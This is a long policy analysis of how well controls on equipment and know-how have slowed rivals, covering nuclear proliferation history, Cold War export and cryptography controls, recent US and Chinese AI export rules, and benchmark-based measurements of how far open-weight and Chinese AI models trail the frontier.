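Iraq spent many billions of dollars and tried several ways of enriching uranium between 1981 and 1991. Its centrifuge programme began in 1987 and, according to Wood and colleagues, floundered until several disaffected German engineers came to help. The Iraqis then built a modified version of an old Urenco machine and tested it just before the Gulf War of January 1991. The war ended the effort, so nobody can say whether Iraq would have succeeded, which is presumably why Kemp says only "possibly". Iraq had also bought equipment from Western firms, and the scandal led the supplier countries to adopt their 1992 guidelines.

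Equipment controls do most against governments that run research poorly. A country that can buy a complete plant, with the supplier's staff to run it, does not need to be good at research. If every supplier refuses, the country has to develop the machines itself and, in Jenkins's paraphrase of Kemp, spend time troubleshooting. Badly managed programmes are worst at this kind of work. Kemp expects governments that run research poorly to be a small minority of those that seek a bomb in future. Montgomery's reading of the research is more hopeful, because personalist regimes, in which one leader dominates, seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments and to succeed less often.

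### Help from other governments

If equipment controls matter, countries that received the equipment anyway should have built bombs more often. Kroenig (2009) tested this in *Importing the Bomb* with yearly data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. Kroenig counted a country as having received "sensitive nuclear assistance" once another state had helped it design or build a bomb, given it a significant amount of bomb-grade material, or helped it with a plant that could produce such material. Research reactors, power reactors and scientific exchanges did not count. Twelve countries met this definition. Of the nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons in the period, three (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance.

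Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates the risk that a country without the bomb will get one in a given year. The model allowed for income, industry, rivalries, alliances, democracy and trade. He then repeated the estimate for countries that already had weapons programmes. As a further check, he matched each year in which a country had received help to a year from a similar country that had not.

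| Comparison | Countries | Risk with help, as a multiple of the risk without it | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 156 | 8.1 | 2.3 to 28 |
| Countries with a weapons programme | 18 | 4.4 | 1.1 to 17 |
| Matched sample | 48 | 12.8 | 1.7 to 96 |

The ranges, which follow from Kroenig's published standard errors, are very wide. Help probably raised the risk, but these data are too imprecise to show whether it did so by a tenth or many times over. The result also depends on just three countries: China, Israel and Pakistan. It held when Kroenig removed any one of them, but not when he removed two.

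Industry had an even larger estimated effect. A country that made its own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity had about 31 times the risk of a similar country below that threshold. The exact figure means little because there were only nine acquisitions, but the result is consistent with Kemp's view that a country's general industrial level matters a great deal.

Kroenig and Kemp nevertheless draw opposite lessons. Kroenig wants scholars to study which states can build a bomb and worry less about which ones want to. Kemp thinks so many states can now build one that governments should concentrate on motives. Much of the disagreement comes from timing. China began receiving help in 1958 and Israel in 1959, well before the period in which Kemp says the barrier faded. Pakistan began receiving it in 1974, while the barrier was fading. Kroenig's three successes therefore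 show that help mattered when the equipment was hard to make, but they are weak evidence of how much it matters now.

The kind of help mattered as well. France built Israel a reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers attend French bomb tests. When China supplied Pakistan with enrichment technology, its technicians stayed until the plant was fully working. Khan's customers mostly got blueprints and parts. Kroenig's measure records only whether a country ever received sensitive help, so it treats all these cases alike. Yet he attributes the failures of Iraq and Taiwan partly to how little sensitive help they received. Measuring how many experts came and how long they stayed might better distinguish the successes from the failures.

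Kroenig also found that countries that had received foreign help with building a civilian research or power reactor were, if anything, less likely to get the bomb. He suggests that some of them may have accepted civilian technology in exchange for giving up weapons, as the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty intended. If so, a blanket ban on nuclear exports would have removed one of their reasons to give up weapons.

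### When help slows a programme down

Montgomery doubts that sensitive nuclear assistance helps recipients much, even when they get it. At least fourteen such transfers took place between 1958 and 2002, and he judges their success limited. His main example is Khan's network, which many regard as the clearest case of technology trade speeding up the spread of nuclear weapons.

The blueprints Khan copied were incomplete and inaccurate, and they described a machine that Urenco had already abandoned. Nobody had written down why its designers chose particular materials or dimensions. Pakistan dropped its own plans for a simpler machine to pursue this one. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the resulting Pakistani design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two years for simpler machines that countries developed themselves. Iran inherited the same problems. It received its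 first blueprints and parts in 1987 and, according to Wood and colleagues, began testing its first full set of connected machines only in April 2006.

The trade also exposed the buyers, because Khan's customers all used similar parts and intelligence services learned what to look for. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that he was supplying Libya, and in 2003 they tracked a shipment from the factory and had the ship intercepted. Knowledge of the machines later helped foreign governments sabotage Iran's plant. North Korea benefited more from the trade because it chose a superior design and quickly learned to make the parts itself. But its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the centrifuges did not make that test happen sooner.

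The comparison between six years and two is weaker evidence against the value of help than it looks. Pakistan was building a more complicated machine with a weak industrial base, and it might have been slow at whatever it tried. Montgomery himself observes that countries which seek help are often the least able to use it. Still, the Khan cases show that a weak programme that steals or buys plans can end up committed to a design it cannot manage. Governments that aim to stop every leak may overestimate the value of some leaks.

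### What a delay is worth

Even Kemp accepts that controls delay a programme. The political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch examined this delay in *Frustration and Delay* (2019), an article on the secondary effects of supply controls. Koch's later book, *Nuclear Decisions* (2023), covers nine countries across three periods that differed in how favourable international conditions were to building a bomb. Koch places the Soviet Union, France and Israel in a permissive early period; Sweden, South Korea and India in a transition; and Pakistan, South Africa and Brazil in the period of organised non-proliferation.

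Koch argues that leaders speed up, slow down, stop and restart nuclear weapons programmes, rather than deciding once to build a bomb and then racing to finish. According to the Arms Control Association's *July/August 2024 Books of Note* (2024), Koch gives equal weight to domestic causes, such as the nuclear agency's independence and the extent of the armed forces' involvement in decisions.

If this is right, delaying a programme can also make it more likely to be cancelled. One that runs three years late may have to survive an election, a budget crisis or a new offer from an ally, any of which could end it. The argument depends on a government that could change its mind, so it is much weaker for one as committed as Stalin's in 1945.

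Koch's nine cases are good evidence that controls and politics interact in this way, but, like the early bomb programmes, they differ too much to give a reliable average delay. Kemp's four-year gap between the Pakistani design and the simpler ones can't be used instead, because it measures the delay from choosing a difficult machine rather than from a control.

### The countries missing from the data

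All of these comparisons depend on which countries are in the sample. Kemp's sample contains countries that went as far as developing centrifuges, so, like the bomb histories, it leaves out governments that controls deterred early on. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that economic and political sanctions work, but that selection effects hide most of their success, because a government that expects punishment may never start a programme. The same reasoning applies to equipment controls, though it is hard to test, since a country without a programme may never have wanted a bomb.

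According to *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, seven countries had built a bomb by the middle of the Cold War, but only two more did so in its later years. After it ended, one country acquired nuclear weapons and another gave them up. The spread of the bomb therefore slowed just as, on Kemp's account, building one was becoming technically easier. Controls may have tightened in time, or fewer governments may have wanted a bomb. Kemp favours the second explanation and points out that most countries able to build a bomb have not done so, often because they value their economic and security ties with the United States. Sagan, another political scientist, warns against separating the two explanations, because access to nuclear technology can affect whether a government wants a weapon, and politics affects how far the technology develops.

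Secrecy also distorts the figures. Kroenig argues that secret transfers generally come to light within a few years, but Iran's centrifuge programme ran for more than fifteen years before outsiders revealed it in 2002. According to the Wilson Center's account of a talk by Lewis, an analyst at the New America Foundation, such programmes stayed hidden partly because most Western experts thought until the mid-1990s that centrifuges were too complex for countries like Iran. Secret programmes that failed early might never be discovered, in which case the success rate among known programmes would be higher than the true rate.

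The last problem is that suppliers do not give help at random. In Kroenig's data, countries that had received sensitive help met the industrial threshold in 75 per cent of the years afterwards and had a long-standing rival in 76 per cent. For countries without help, the figures were 23 and 27 per cent. Help went mostly to countries that already had the means and a motive to build a bomb. Kroenig's matching corrects for these two differences, but it cannot correct for determination, which nobody measured. Determined countries probably look harder for a supplier and work harder afterwards, which would make help seem more useful than it was. The tendency of weak countries to seek help, which Montgomery points out, biases the estimate the other way, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

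### When equipment controls hold

Equipment controls work as long as the target's industry cannot make the controlled item. "Industry" here has to include the ability to run a research programme, because Libya's failure is otherwise hard to explain. By Kemp's account, most countries could make basic centrifuges by the end of the 1980s, but not high-performance ones. The same control can therefore fail against a government that wants a few bombs and work against one that needs an efficient plant.

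How long the controls work depends on how far behind the target starts and how fast it catches up. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* applies similar reasoning to AI: as the cost of acquiring a capability falls, more actors find it worth having, so export controls and limits on cloud access work only for a limited period. To build centrifuges, the target's industry had to reach a fixed level, which was a matter of time. The level required for the most advanced AI chips keeps rising, so domestic producers have to improve faster than the leaders to close the gap. A rival that can do what it wants with older chips faces a fixed standard, as the centrifuge builder did.

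## The policy record on controlling unclassified research, 1976 to 2026

American law treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it. No such rule covered computers, semiconductors or most work on cryptography. Companies developed them largely for commercial customers, universities taught them, and much of the research appeared in journals. A government that wanted to keep this know-how from a rival had to restrict information that was already circulating. AI began in the same position, so these fields are a closer precedent for it than nuclear weapons are.

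### Controlling know-how before products

By the mid-1970s the United States was trading more with the Soviet bloc, and its officials spent much of their licensing effort on finished goods. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) argued that they had their priorities backwards. It is usually called the Bucy report, after J. Fred Bucy of the chipmaker Texas Instruments, who led the task force. Its four subcommittees, which studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, all concluded that design and manufacturing knowledge most needed protecting. A country that learns to make computers, rather than just buying one, can go on to make better ones, and nobody can take that knowledge back.

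The task force wanted the tightest controls on three kinds of export: detailed instruction in design and manufacturing; "keystone" equipment, meaning the one special machine that completes a production line of otherwise ordinary tools; and products that came with extensive know-how for operating or maintaining them. It would have freed most other product sales, because taking a product apart rarely revealed how its maker currently produced it.

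The subcommittees rated 17 ways in which technology passes from one country to another. Some of their ratings were:

| Effectiveness | Ways of passing on technology |
|---|---|
| High in all four industries | Complete factories ready to run; licences with extensive teaching; joint ventures; technical exchanges with continuing contact |
| Medium to high | Engineering documents and data; consulting; licences that include know-how |
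| Low in all four industries | Licences without know-how; products sold without operating data; commercial literature; trade exhibits |

The task force judged that recipients learned most when the supplier actively taught them. This fits the nuclear record, in which France built plants for Israel and trained its scientists, while Khan's customers mostly had to work from blueprints and parts. But the ratings were the judgement of industry insiders, whose companies stood to gain from lighter controls on products, and the task force itself called the ranking "obviously arbitrary".

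The subcommittees' ranking probably holds for part of what AI developers know. A full training recipe, with its many small choices about data and its history of failed attempts, resembles a manufacturing process. But a technique that fits in a paragraph can be learned without a teacher, from the kind of literature the subcommittees rated lowest.

The task force also called a technological lead extremely perishable. The leader has to make each improvement itself, while the follower makes its own improvements and also picks up what has become common knowledge. When both countries are improving the same technology in small steps, the gap therefore narrows even with controls, which can at most preserve a useful lead for a while. The task force was more hopeful about leads based on conceptual breakthroughs. Few people understand a breakthrough at first, its owners know that it is valuable, and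 a rival may need to build a new base of experience before using it.

The transformer does not fit this argument well. The task force had assumed that owners would guard their breakthroughs, but Google researchers published the transformer in 2017.

It found that companies did not always guard everything else. In three of the four industries, some companies sold know-how that their competitors regarded as proprietary, tempted by cash or by exclusive access to a communist country's market. The jet engine industry, with few suppliers, long development cycles and very high investment costs, was the exception, although a recent incident had raised doubts even there. Frontier AI also has few suppliers and high costs, but its development cycles are short.

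### A 700-page list

Congress adopted the task force's central idea in the *Export Administration Act of 1979*. It required the Secretary of Defense to draw up a list of militarily critical technologies and copied the three categories almost word for word. The amended law also required officials to loosen controls on products as they tightened controls on the know-how behind them.

The list itself failed. By 1982 it ran to about 700 pages, and part of it was classified, so some exporters could not read the rules they were supposed to follow. GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in *Defense Technologies* (2006) that the Pentagon's critical technologies lists rarely informed export decisions. In 2013 GAO found that officials at three departments still thought the main list outdated and too broad. Pentagon officials reviewing export licences relied on experts they knew instead of the list.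 Any official list of critical AI techniques would face the same problem and would probably go out of date sooner.

The purpose of the controls shifted too, as the historians Mario Daniels and John Krige show in *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America* (2022). According to *Cold Controls*, Bunk's review of the book, policy at the height of the Cold War aimed to keep a strategic lead over the Soviet Union and to build up American industry. When foreign competition in semiconductors grew in the 1980s, market share took priority. A control can meet one of these aims and fail another, which makes the record as a whole harder to judge.

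### What leaked from universities

In the early 1980s American officials worried that the Soviet Union was building weapons with the help of American science, and some called for limits on papers and conferences. The Defense Department and the National Academies agreed to set up a panel, led by the former Cornell president Dale Corson, to examine the problem. The fields it might study, under its terms of reference, included cryptology and artificial intelligence. The intelligence agencies gave its members secret briefings, and gave six members more detailed ones.

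The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) found that much American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open research accounted for very little of it. Intelligence officials said that about 70 per cent of the militarily significant technology had come through Soviet and East European intelligence services, and attributed only "a small percentage" to communications involving scientists and students. The report found that none of the cases of serious loss it examined had resulted directly from open scientific communication.

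This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The intelligence services gathered material openly as well as secretly, so the 70 per cent may include information they read in open sources. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people to sift unclassified material from around the world. American agencies had also only just begun to collect the data, and the committee responsible for it received its assignment in late 1981. The National Academies panel explained that to prove open research had done harm, analysts would have had to trace information from an American source into a particular Soviet weapon, then do the same for many other cases. A smuggled machine is much easier to trace than a paper that saved a Soviet laboratory six months. The panel accepted that people could interpret its negative finding in different ways.

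The panel largely agreed with Bucy about know-how. It thought people acquire practical skill by working in a laboratory for a long time, and that published science was of little use to a manufacturer without the "recipe" for making the product. It therefore worried more about foreign visitors who joined research projects, especially in microelectronics, than about journals.

The National Academies panel argued for openness because secrecy would also slow the United States. Critics find errors in published work, researchers build on one another's newest ideas, and good students avoid fields in which they cannot publish. The panel's main example was the transistor, whose developers freely shared what they knew in the early 1950s. This greatly stimulated the American electronics and computer industries. The panel called this approach "security by accomplishment", in contrast to security by secrecy.

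One successful example does not show how much controls slow research, and the panel did not measure the effect. The argument also depends on the leader gaining more from openness than its rival. That was plausible in 1982, because Soviet weapons designers were conservative and secrecy separated them from Soviet scientists. It is less plausible when the rival's developers can use a new paper within weeks, as capable AI companies can.

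The panel would have allowed restrictions on university research only if the technology met all of four conditions:

- It is developing rapidly, and the science reaches applications quickly.
- It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

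Even then, the panel preferred mild measures in most cases. The government could bar citizens of certain countries from working on a project it funded, or take 60 days to ask for changes to a manuscript, but the university would keep the right to publish. AI clearly meets the first condition and arguably the second and third. The fourth is the hardest to meet, because China has strong AI developers of its own, though a particular American technique might meet it until someone in China discovered it.

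### The exclusion for fundamental research

The government did not immediately accept the panel's advice. In December 1982 the White House issued a study order, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), telling agencies to prepare a policy for protecting "sensitive, but unclassified" scientific information. Three years later President Reagan issued a nearly opposite policy, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually known as NSDD-189. It cited the Corson panel's findings and kept the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible".

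The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production. If national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research, the government must classify it, and agencies have to consider classification before they award the money. Research that they leave unclassified is subject only to restrictions that a statute imposes.

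Scientists generally welcomed the directive. A 1985 editorial, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, called it a milestone in a debate that had begun with the Bucy report. But *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole. The directive's reference to statutes did leave some room for controls, because American export controls rest on statutes.

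Universities still rely on the exclusion. Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021), a guide for its researchers, explains that information produced by fundamental research is exempt from the "deemed export" rules, under which telling a foreign national in the United States about a controlled technology counts as an export. Research loses the exemption if someone restricts publication of the results.

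The exclusion therefore depends on whether researchers intend to publish, whatever the subject. A professor's paper on a new way to train AI models qualifies, but the same method does not if a company keeps it secret. The directive also covers only federally funded work, and frontier developers pay for most of their own research. It would not stop the government from controlling AI companies' unpublished know-how, but it would not help either, because these companies have no research grants to which an agency could attach conditions.

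### Did the controls slow the Soviet Union?

Better evidence about Soviet methods came from a KGB officer whom Western agencies called Farewell. In 1981 he gave the West papers detailing how Moscow acquired Western technology. A National Academies panel later reviewed them in *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a chapter of a 1987 report. The papers indicated that Soviet collectors had fully met more than 3,500 specific requests for Western hardware and documents between 1976 and 1980, about half of the total, and estimated the research savings at $800 million. The officials who wrote these figures had a reason to exaggerate their success, although their estimate of the savings may also have left out some costs.

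About 70 per cent of the acquired items were under Western export controls. (The Corson panel's 70 per cent is a different figure, the share obtained through intelligence services.) The proportion stayed much the same in 1981–1985, when the controls were tighter. Controls therefore did not stop the Soviet Union from getting many of the things it wanted, but the proportion does not measure how many more it would have got without them. Tighter rules also put more items on the controlled list, which could raise the proportion even if fewer goods got through.

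Despite all this, the panel judged that the Soviet Union was still five to ten years behind the West in most dual-use technologies and was not catching up. Soviet collectors had been especially busy in microelectronics, where the Corson panel had listed hundreds of chip-making machines that together could have met all Soviet military needs. The 1987 panel thought copying Western products might even have kept the Soviets behind, because the products were usually out of date by the time the Soviets had copied them. It also noted that American companies needed great care and considerable time to reproduce a product at their own foreign factories, even with all the equipment and full details of the process.

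The Soviet lag is good evidence that stolen equipment and documents are not enough to make a country competitive in a fast-moving field, but weak evidence that export controls worked. The Soviet system gave designers little reason to innovate, so the country might have lagged without any controls. The panel also considered the most damaging channel to be espionage, which export controls do little to prevent.

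### Cryptography

Encryption was the clearest test of whether the United States could restrain an idea that fits on a few pages. For decades government agencies had dominated serious work on codes. In 1976 and 1977 university researchers published methods of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate privately without first sharing a secret key. An employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, warned an engineering society by letter that such publications might violate arms export rules. He said he was writing as a private citizen. The researchers continued to publish despite the warning.

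The government then tried a voluntary arrangement in which cryptographers could send their manuscripts to the NSA, which could negotiate changes before publication. The Corson panel thought this was unlikely to work in other fields because cryptography's situation was unique. Voluntary review cannot stop an author who is determined to publish, though it can catch accidental disclosures by cooperative authors. The basic ideas were also already public.

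Software was harder to control. The United States classed strong encryption programs as munitions, so exporters needed a licence, and officials generally allowed only weak keys in mass-market products. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Because the export rules did not cover printed books, his supporters published the program's code on paper, and volunteers in Europe later scanned a version of it into a computer.

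The government also met resistance in the courts. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that computer code is speech protected by the Constitution. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. Meanwhile, software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and internet commerce needed strong encryption. The government moved most encryption off the munitions list at the end of 1996. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export most retail encryption products after a review, and people to post source code publicly if they notified the government.

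The controls failed to contain the knowledge, but they did affect the software ordinary people used. American companies sold weakened versions of their browsers abroad for several years, and in 1995 a French student broke one of the weak keys in about eight days. A large company selling a product had to obey the rules, while a programmer giving away code could often get around them. AI developers include both kinds. A company that sells access to a closed model is easy to regulate, but a licensing rule can do very little about a technique once somebody has posted it online.

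### Rules for AI weights and know-how

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that mainly limited how many advanced chips different countries could buy. It also put export controls on model weights for the first time. These controls covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that few if any models had then reached, and exempted open-weight models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it, calling it too complex and bureaucratic. The rule therefore provides no evidence about whether weight controls work.

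The rule controlled the finished model but not the methods used to make it, roughly the reverse of what Bucy recommended. Controlling the product makes more sense for weights than for a jet engine, because a thief can copy weights at almost no cost and use them at once. But the rule would have done little to stop a rival from learning how to train a similar model.

China has proposed something closer to Bucy's approach. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the additions include technologies for models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and computing clusters. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026),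 in the state-run Global Times, gives examples of what China would ban outright, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve national defence. Companies could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules.

The draft treats running a model overseas as an export if the model contains restricted technology. It does not cover access through a programming interface, which lets foreign customers use a model without receiving its weights or code. It also exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, according to AsiaOne. The draft therefore mainly targets unpublished know-how.

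Both governments thus exempted published AI work from their controls, as the United States had already done for fundamental research and, eventually, for encryption code. The Constitution was one reason for the American exemption. China's leaders face no comparable limit from the courts, so their exemption suggests that the practical reason may be enough, which is that governments cannot use licences to take back what anyone can download. China's government may also want Chinese open-weight models to spread. Whatever the reason, the exemption leaves a large gap in the controls, because little remains to be controlled once a developer has published its best methods.

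People are harder to control than documents. US export law covers oral disclosure to foreign nationals, so it can affect whom an American company may assign to work on a controlled technology. It does not treat an American researcher's move from one American company to another as an export, even if it spreads know-how to an employer with weaker security. Bucy's task force had a similar worry about Americans who worked as consultants abroad. It observed that export law applied to them, but that they might not know this and the government might never find out if they broke it.

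China's draft is too recent to show any effect. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since 16 October, but the full list is not yet in force. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine management not directed at any particular country. If China enforces the revision strictly, the first sign may be that Chinese developers run fewer of their closed models in foreign data centres. Foreign companies might take much longer to notice that they were missing a Chinese technique, and would notice only if they failed to find it themselves.

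## Measured lags: how long AI developers keep a lead

A control on know-how is worthwhile only if it keeps the know-how with its owner for longer. The American lead in atomic bombs lasted four years, even with Soviet spies inside the project. People who doubt that anyone can guard AI secrets usually say that leads in AI last months, and the measurements mostly support this. The best followers are measured to be three to ten months behind, depending on which developers count as followers and which tests the researchers use. But these measurements compare finished models, so they don't show how quickly ideas spread.

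### From test scores to months

A benchmark is a standard set of scored tasks, and it stops being informative once every new model gets nearly all of it right. Comparing models released years apart therefore requires a scale that joins old benchmarks to new ones. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one such scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach, which resembles a technique from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams.

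Each AI model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is:

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When capability equals difficulty, the formula gives 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly the score rises from there. In Epoch AI's example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 points should go from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML, and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI fits C, D and α to all the known scores together, so a model doesn't need a score on every benchmark. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

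A point does not stand for a fixed amount of capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the points to IQ points, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. A lag in months avoids much of this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. It is measured by taking the follower's best score and finding when the leading models first reached that level.

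Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 in the table that Epoch AI published in May. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored slightly lower, at 150.0. The first model to score above 151.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind.

That figure is less certain than it looks. By September, Epoch AI had rescored Kimi K2.6 at 151.0, with a 90 per cent range of 149.4 to 152.6. The lag is still five months at the top of that range, but at the bottom GPT-5 would have been the first model to reach the score, and the lag would be more than eight months. Because the frontier moves in jumps, an error of a point or two can add about three months to the measured lag.

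A gap in points can also grow while the lag in months hardly changes. On the day Kimi K2.6 came out, the best available model was GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.7, about 6 points ahead. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to nearly 8 points but lengthened the lag by only three days. Faster progress at the frontier has the same effect over a longer period. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose by 6 points a year before "reasoning" models arrived in September 2024 and by 14 points a year afterwards. A follower that stayed six months behind would have gone from 3 points behind to 7.

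### What the measurements show

In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average since January 2023. The gap had sometimes closed. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months.

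This is poor evidence that the lag is growing. The October estimate had a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and between the two estimates Epoch AI switched from averaging over score levels to averaging over days. Both estimates also count a follower as having caught up unless the leader's score is significantly better, which shortens the measured lag. If Epoch AI had required a strictly higher score, the May figure would have been six months.

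Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The longest gap ran from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the first Chinese model that surpassed it, in May 2024. The average lag is longer than that for open-weight models, probably because Meta made some of the best open-weight models in those years and because a daily average gives a lot of weight to GPT-4's long lead.

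The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found that DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model released in April 2026, was about eight months behind. CAISI used nine benchmarks, including two that it describes as held out and uncontaminated. The model was about eight and a half months behind on Epoch AI's September scores. But Kimi K2.6, another Chinese model released four days before DeepSeek V4, was only five months behind. Published lags differ partly because researchers tested different Chinese models.

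The lag also depends on the skill being measured. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the leading American models at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). On Epoch AI's index it was 4.4 months behind. It did much worse than the American leaders when British and American government testers tried it on offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The evidence for that gap is fairly thin, because CAISI, the American tester, estimated the model's overall cyber capability from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

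*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), measures how far Moonshot's Kimi K3 is behind the US frontier on two indexes. The lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and 4.4 to 5.3 months on an early estimate of the model's Epoch score. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 per cent of its weight to short coding problems and agents, where Moonshot's models do well.

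For cyber skills in general, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months on its own cyber index. The two institutions used different tests, so the later figure does not mean that the lag grew after July.

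| Follower and leader | Source | Published | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models and the overall frontier, since 2023 | Epoch AI | October 2025 | 3 |
| Chinese and American models, since 2023 | Epoch AI | data to December 2025 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| DeepSeek V4 and American models | CAISI | 2026 | 8 |
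| Open-weight and closed models, cyber skills | AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Kimi K3 and the overall frontier | calculated from Epoch AI's scores | September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyber skills | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) relays Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6 per cent for June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May. The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent in October. These are differences in test scores and don't directly measure time. When two models both get most of a test right, their scores can differ by only 3 per cent even if one model is many months behind the other.

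### Why private tests show a longer lag

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each benchmark, the researchers set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and timed how long after the first closed model an open-weight model crossed each one. Open-weight models were about four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks, whose questions model developers can download, and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose owners keep the questions secret.

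The most likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models prepare more for the public tests. They may fail to remove the test questions from the training data or train on very similar tasks. Either would raise a model's score more than it improves the model's ability. Epoch AI accepts that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and that its four-month figure may therefore be too low.

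Some of the difference may come from how testers run the models. To keep their questions secret, they often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies instead of the developers, and some hosts run the models slightly badly. OpenAI has also had access to part of one of the private benchmarks, FrontierMath, which could have made closed models look further ahead than they were. So the private figure may be somewhat too high, but it is probably closer to the truth for work that nobody has turned into a test. On a new benchmark about assembling IKEA furniture, which developers had little reason to train for, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months.

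The same analysis found that, on both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around January 2025 and had grown since. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. They divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open-weight models took to match each era's first leading model. The time roughly halved with each era, to 8.5 months for reasoning models and 4.8 months for the latest generation, which is built to carry out long tasks.

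The trend is weak because it rests on three points and on benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues picked by hand. They scored Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, far below GPT-3.5 Turbo and dated the first catch-up to July 2024. On Epoch AI's index, Llama 2 was about level with the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. If Epoch AI is right, the first gap closed a year earlier and the data no longer show the lag halving. Cloutier and colleagues also mention that Kimi K3 outscored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but that they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

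### A lag is not a forecast

All these lags measure how long ago the leader could first do what the follower can do now. A government worried about a new capability wants to know how long its rivals will take to reach it, which can be a very different length of time.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and the first Chinese model to outscore it on Epoch AI's index was Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, so o3's lead over Chinese models lasted nine months. Yet Kimi K2.5 was less than six months behind the frontier when it was released, because it scored somewhat higher than o3, and no model had reached that score before GPT-5 in August 2025.

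A backward-looking lag also leaves out every advance that followers have not matched yet. If Chinese developers stopped improving today, the measured lag would grow by only one day each day, so it would take months to look unusual. AISI makes a similar point about its cyber results. Open-weight models had nearly caught up with what closed models could do in February 2026, but in April two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. Its July result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

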